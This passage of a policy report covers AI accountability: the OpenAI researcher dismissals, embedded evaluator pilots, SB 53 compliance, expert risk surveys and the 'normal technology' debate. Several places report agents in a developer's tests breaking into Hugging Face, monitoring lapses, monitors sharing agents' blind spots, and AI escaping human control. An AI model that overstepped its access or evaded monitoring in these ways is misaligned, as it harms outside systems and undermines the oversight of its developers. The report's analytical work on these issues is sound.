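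Some of the conflicts arise at the planning stage. Product-safety standards start from a product's intended use and likely users, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. The standards also call for goals about outcomes, such as no single failure causing a death. Aircraft regulators also set a maximum probability of about one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would destroy the aircraft. AI companies' capability thresholds describe what a model can do but don't specify how much harm is acceptable. Two developers could therefore use the same threshold and safeguards while accepting very different chances of disaster.

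Developers have a partial excuse because they lack the decades of failure data that aircraft makers have. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank the hazards they identified because the necessary data aren't public. Existing AI standards offer limited help because most cover systems built for one narrow purpose. But a company doesn't need new science to name the person who can halt a deployment, or to record who approved an exception. If a company lacks those assignments in practice as well as in its documents, it could make them within weeks.

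### Ways to hold a developer to account

Holding a developer to account requires someone outside it to learn what happened and be able to impose a consequence. Several instruments help with this.

| Instrument | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published risk report | The developer's reasons, which others can later compare with events | The developer chooses what to include |
| Outside audit | A check by people who didn't do the work | The developer usually controls access |
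| Incident report | Facts about a real failure | It comes after the event, and only if someone notices |
| Whistleblower protection | Knowledge that managers leave out of reports | Employees may still fear for their careers |
| Liability | Compensation for victims and a reason to take care | Victims must show who caused the harm |
| Insurance | Money to pay claims, and a price for risk | One shared fault can cause more claims than an insurer can pay |

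The Hugging Face break-in shows that employees can supply information a company leaves out. Months before it, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the congressional letter, which cites The New York Times. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. When OpenAI answered an earlier letter from Congress in August, it didn't mention these warnings, Constantin reports.

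Liability can cover failures that rule-makers did not foresee, but several companies usually contribute to what an agent does. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes it as an open question whether AI developers or their customers should be accountable.

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms for $1 million each, and each firm has a 1% chance a year of losing the full amount. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about 100 claims a year and will rarely have to pay more than $130 million. If every loss comes from one shared fault, the insurer pays $10 billion about one year in a hundred and nothing in the other years. It would probably cap or exclude such losses, which would leave the systemic risk with the firms or the public. It would also have a strong reason to ask each customer which model its agents use, and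 the answers would help a regulator measure how many firms depend on the same model.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. The dispute that followed is largely about what staff may share with outside evaluators and how they may share it.

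OpenAI said that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also said they had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI has not made the details public.

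The researchers tell a different story in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). They believe that they never dealt with outsiders except as their jobs required, and they deny leaking to the press. Each also gave a separate account:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him that the reason was how he communicated with METR, but not what he had done wrong.
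- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, and the letter says that she reported the mistake within minutes.

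OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research and was one of the three outside investigators of the break-in. This is weak evidence for either side. A company can't check staff messages that have disappeared, but many people use the setting for ordinary privacy, and having it on doesn't show that anyone sent a secret.

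The main dispute is over whether OpenAI's policies were clear. The company says they are, but the researchers say it was still writing them during an unprecedented investigation. Outsiders could largely settle the matter by comparing the policies in force at the time with what the three researchers shared, but neither is public. METR declined to comment. On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal.

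Even if OpenAI is right about the violations, employees who don't know which contacts it punished may avoid evaluators altogether. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. This would help whichever account is true. In an internal memo, a research leader said the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations.

California's SB 53 protects disclosures about catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with authority over the matter. It doesn't cover disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR.

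### Outside auditors inside OpenAI

On September 12, before the dismissals, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to narrow that access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its terms in detail:

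- Its staff work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December and study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally.
- OpenAI pays for computing and equipment, but not for the work.
- OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI may request the removal of non-public information from the published report, but a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation receives the full version.
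- Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models.

The last restriction is important because an internal-only model was behind most of the Hugging Face incident. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, it could tell the committee but not the public. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research has a larger team and more time, with six people working for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). But its staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them and isn't on an approved list. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's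 internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but says it doesn't meet Altman's promise. Both points seem right. The assessors can learn a good deal about whether OpenAI's tests detect deceptive models. They are less likely to learn whether warnings reach the people who can act on them, because an employee with a complaint may not want the company involved in the conversation.

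Independence is also difficult in such a small field. Balesni, for example, was a founding member of Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI. The pilot's rules include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

### First evidence of compliance

Publication is the easiest duty to check under SB 53. Anthropic published *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. The news site TensorFeed reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep a voluntary policy, which they can revise when they like, and a separate document written to comply with the law. An auditor therefore has to check which document contains a given promise.

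It is harder to establish whether developers follow their published commitments. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, but did not do so when it released its Astra models (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face incident and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Neither the allegation nor the open investigation establishes a violation, but the allegation shows one benefit of compulsory publication, because the Midas Project could compare OpenAI's conduct with a written commitment.

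Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 gets companies to disclose what they intend to do but doesn't verify that they comply. A subpoena can obtain records that a company would never publish, but in this case it came after the harm. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

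Compliance may also require little change. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state laws with international rules, finds that the state proposals that became law were modest and matched what the industry already did.

There is less public evidence about the EU's Code of Practice, partly because enforcement began only in August 2026. Developers must publish summaries of their reports to the AI Office only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. This is evidence that the documents improved, but it doesn't show whether staff follow them. The AI Office can demand records that would show this, but it may not be able to publish what it finds.

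## What expert reviews and surveys conclude

No fleet-wide disaster has yet happened for researchers to study, and auditors see only part of what companies do, so governments that have to act rely partly on expert judgement. Researchers gather this judgement by reviewing what experts have published, surveying them, or having a large group of them write a joint report.

### What academics mean by systemic risk

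In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Risto Uuk and colleagues searched three academic databases for work on artificial intelligence that used phrases such as "systemic risk", "catastrophic harm" or "societal impact". They found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers screened each one independently, and 86 made the final selection.

From these, the team drew 13 categories of risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security, and warfare. They also listed 50 sources of risk, including the speed at which AI systems operate and unclear responsibility for harm.

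Uuk and colleagues recorded what academics discuss without judging how plausible it is. Their search would also have missed a paper on cascading software failures that used none of their search terms.

None of the review's 13 categories is specifically about the failure of a component that many systems share, or about errors that pass between agents. The review concludes that systemic risks tend to build up gradually and rarely have a single source, whereas a faulty update that stopped 10,000 agents would be sudden and have exactly one. This is partly a difference of definition, because the review follows the EU's AI Act and deliberately departs from the meaning of "systemic risk" in finance.

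### Which measures experts favoured in 2024

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts what developers should do about such risks. They approached 303 people, chosen for their publications, leadership roles and conference work or recommended by colleagues. In August 2024, 76 completed the survey, and another 29 started but did not finish it.

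Respondents rated 27 measures against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction and other serious threats to public health, and harmful bias. The table shows five of the highest-rated measures.

| Measure | Share who agreed it would be effective (range across the four risks) |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
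| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits of models before release | 62–87% |
| Outside checks of how a company tests its models | 63–83% |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66–75% |

Each respondent also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together, and almost two-thirds included outside audits. At least 91% considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible.

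For these figures, respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it. Real companies may do worse. OpenAI's staff, for example, traced an alert to the ExploitGym test but let the test continue.

The low response rate also leaves much room for error. If 80% of the 76 respondents (61 people) favoured a measure, support among all 303 could be anywhere from 20% to 95%, depending on what the other 227 thought. Only about six respondents worked in industry and about eight specialised in critical infrastructure. Uuk and two co-authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the AI Safety Index.

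The survey's list of measures limits what readers can learn from it about agents. One measure would restrict a model's autonomy and use of tools, but none addresses how many firms depend on one model or how agents affect each other. Incident reporting comes closest to addressing these issues, because an authority that compared reports could notice the same fault at many firms.

### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

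A larger and newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covered the risks themselves. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds.

For each risk they knew well, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if organisations and governments continued their existing practices. Dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With practical, cost-effective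 efforts to reduce risk, both estimates fell to about 12%, but none of the 24 fell below 5%. Risks from interacting agents were among the 24 but not among the five most severe.

An average of 21.5% may differ from what a typical expert would have said. If four experts say 5% and a fifth says 85%, their average is 21%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about catastrophic outcomes. The 18 risks also can't be combined into one overall probability, because the survey didn't ask how they were related. With a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if they all had the same trigger.

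The experts may also be unusually worried. Some volunteered, and 20% of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. Each expert rated only risks in their own field. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though mostly because they asked about much worse outcomes, such as 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues also cite research in which subject experts assigned much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records did.

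The experts agreed more about who is responsible. For most risks, they assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, but saw users and the public as most vulnerable. This matches the market failure described earlier, in which companies bear only part of the harm they may cause. The survey didn't cover which safeguards work.

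### The International AI Safety Report on agents and safeguards

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents as riskier than systems that only produce text, because people have fewer chances to step in before a failure does harm. It warns that errors can spread between agents, and that agents built on the same model or using the same tools may fail together. But it finds little evidence of such failures in systems already in use. It covers evidence published before December 2025, so it misses the Hugging Face break-in and most of the experiments with agent teams described above.

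The report concluded that AI systems couldn't yet escape human control in a lasting way, partly because agents reliably failed at longer tasks. At the time, agents could dependably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By late 2026 they could often complete a day's work. This weakens one of the reasons for thinking AI systems couldn't escape control, though it doesn't show that they now could.

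The report favours managing risk through "defence-in-depth", meaning several independent safeguards, so that if one fails another may still prevent harm. It compares this to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing together against an infection. Safeguards that fail for the same reasons add little, as when AI monitors share the blind spots of the agents they monitor. The report adds that layered safeguards mainly address accidents, malfunctions and misuse, and may do less against systemic risks, by which it means the effects of widespread AI use on society.

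There is little evidence that safeguards work in practice. According to the report, attackers still often get past them, few outsiders have checked whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, and it is too early to judge the effects of new laws. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) had already found "significant disagreement" about whether existing approaches were appropriate or sufficient. Some of the disagreement is technical. For example, Ziosi and colleagues list as an open question whether "unlearning", which tries to remove a dangerous ability from a finished model, can durably reduce risk.

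### Why societal resilience became a fourth area of research

The first Singapore Consensus, in 2025, divided safety research into three areas: assessing risks, developing safe systems, and controlling them once they are in use. The 2026 edition, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, added societal resilience as a fourth, on the grounds that growing numbers of accidents and cases of misuse had shown prevention alone to be insufficient. Models that anyone can download strengthen the case for resilience, because nobody can recall them. The contributors estimated that these models were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

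Resilience is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. For the hospital group with the purchasing agent, it could mean keeping two weeks of spare gloves and having staff who can still place orders by hand. These measures help whether the agent fails because of a shared fault, an attack or a cause nobody foresaw, so they suit risks that are hard to predict. But reserves planned for one group's shortage may not be enough if many groups run short at the same time.

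The research agenda for this area includes monitoring the wider AI ecosystem, responding to incidents, and building institutions for agents, such as systems that trace an agent's actions to its owner. Most of this work is unproven, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls efforts to build resilience to AI uneven and largely untested. The Singapore contributors also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents if developers had had stronger reasons to use them. Work on resilience therefore does not justify neglecting prevention.

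Support for resilience extends beyond safety researchers. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* (2026), the vast majority of respondents wanted institutions to lead a coordinated effort to build resilience. The center invited more than 4,000 experts and describes the exercise as non-scientific, so the results are better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is.

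### The argument that AI is a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour resilience, but they reject much of the reasoning behind the rules for frontier models. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), "normal" means that AI belongs alongside electricity, the car and the internet, not that it is unimportant (Thompson, 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*).

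*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, distinguishes what a model can do from what people use it for. A high score on an exam shows progress in AI methods, but that progress has little effect until someone builds a useful product and organisations change how they work. The paper's main analogy is electrification. Factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors, and the large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and jobs. Because safety rules and the need for proof hold adoption back, Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, and this delay would give society time to adapt.

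They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that people are powerful because of their tools and that AI can be one of those tools. A more capable system therefore needn't take control away from people, who can keep it through audits, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers, least privilege and mathematical proofs about software.

On this view, harm depends heavily on how people use a model. A model asked for a persuasive email often can't tell whether it is for advertising or fraud, while an email provider can look at the sender, the links and thousands of similar messages. Many defences therefore work best where the harm would occur. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because this concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a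 normal technology.

Much of this fits lifecycle risk management. The ten principles for agents include least privilege, monitoring and the ability to stop a system. The main disagreement is about where to intervene. Under the EU's Code and the companies' frameworks, a model's capabilities alone count as a warning and can hold back its release, while Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on how people deploy it. Their worry about single points of failure also supports the concern about common exposure. CrowdStrike's update, for example, involved ordinary technology but caused a systemic failure.

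People have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, and the Singapore contributors report that revenue from frontier models grew by more than 400% in a year. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can get an AI tool instantly and still take a long time to integrate it into their work, according to daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a summary of their reply to critics. Nearly half of agents' actions in Anthropic's usage data were in software engineering, which gives their argument some support.

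The rush to install OpenClaw is harder to reconcile with cautious adoption. The Hugging Face break-in is a more serious problem for the thesis because it happened during a developer's own tests, where no deployer could have restrained the agents. Hugging Face's monitoring detected the attack, as an advocate of resilience would hope, but only after agents had got in.

AI research could be another exception. A developer can use its newest model immediately, without waiting for customers or regulators, and METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic suggests that this is already having an effect. If each model helps to build the next, capabilities could improve faster than other organisations can adapt, even if hospitals adopt AI slowly.

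In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that one product shouldn't change anyone's view of AI's overall course. They are responding to the many readers who became interested in the essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. By the same reasoning, one impressive model doesn't refute their view. Better evidence would be how soon hospitals, banks and power grids let agents take irreversible actions without approval.

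*AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in expecting the labour market to still be recognisable in 2035. It objects that AI might still change human life more than any earlier technology, which would make "normal" misleading. Both views can be right about the next few years. The practical choice is how much to spend now on a danger that may come later or not at all.

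### Agreement that may mean less than it seems

Agreement among expert reports is weaker evidence when the same people wrote them. At least five people, including Stephen Casper and Malcolm Murray, are named as contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the 2026 Singapore Consensus and the Delphi study. Yoshua Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report and helped steer the 2026 Consensus. The International AI Safety Report also cites the first Singapore Consensus, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites both. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but it means the reports are not separate confirmations of the same conclusions.

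Experts can also agree that a measure would reduce a risk while disagreeing about how large the risk is. Suppose a fleet-wide failure would cost $100 billion, and a safeguard that costs $1 billion a year would halve its chance. An expert who puts the yearly chance at 10% expects the safeguard to save $5 billion a year. One who puts it at 0.1% expects it to save $50 million, a twentieth of its cost. Both could tell a survey that the safeguard would effectively reduce the risk, but only the first would want to pay for it. Uuk and colleagues warn that their survey's percentages aren't endorsements, because the survey didn't fully account for costs.

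Joint reports can contain similar disagreements. Kapoor was in the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Narayanan was a senior adviser, alongside people who think AI could cause human extinction. They could all work on it because the report makes no policy recommendations and describes the dispute over loss of control without settling it.
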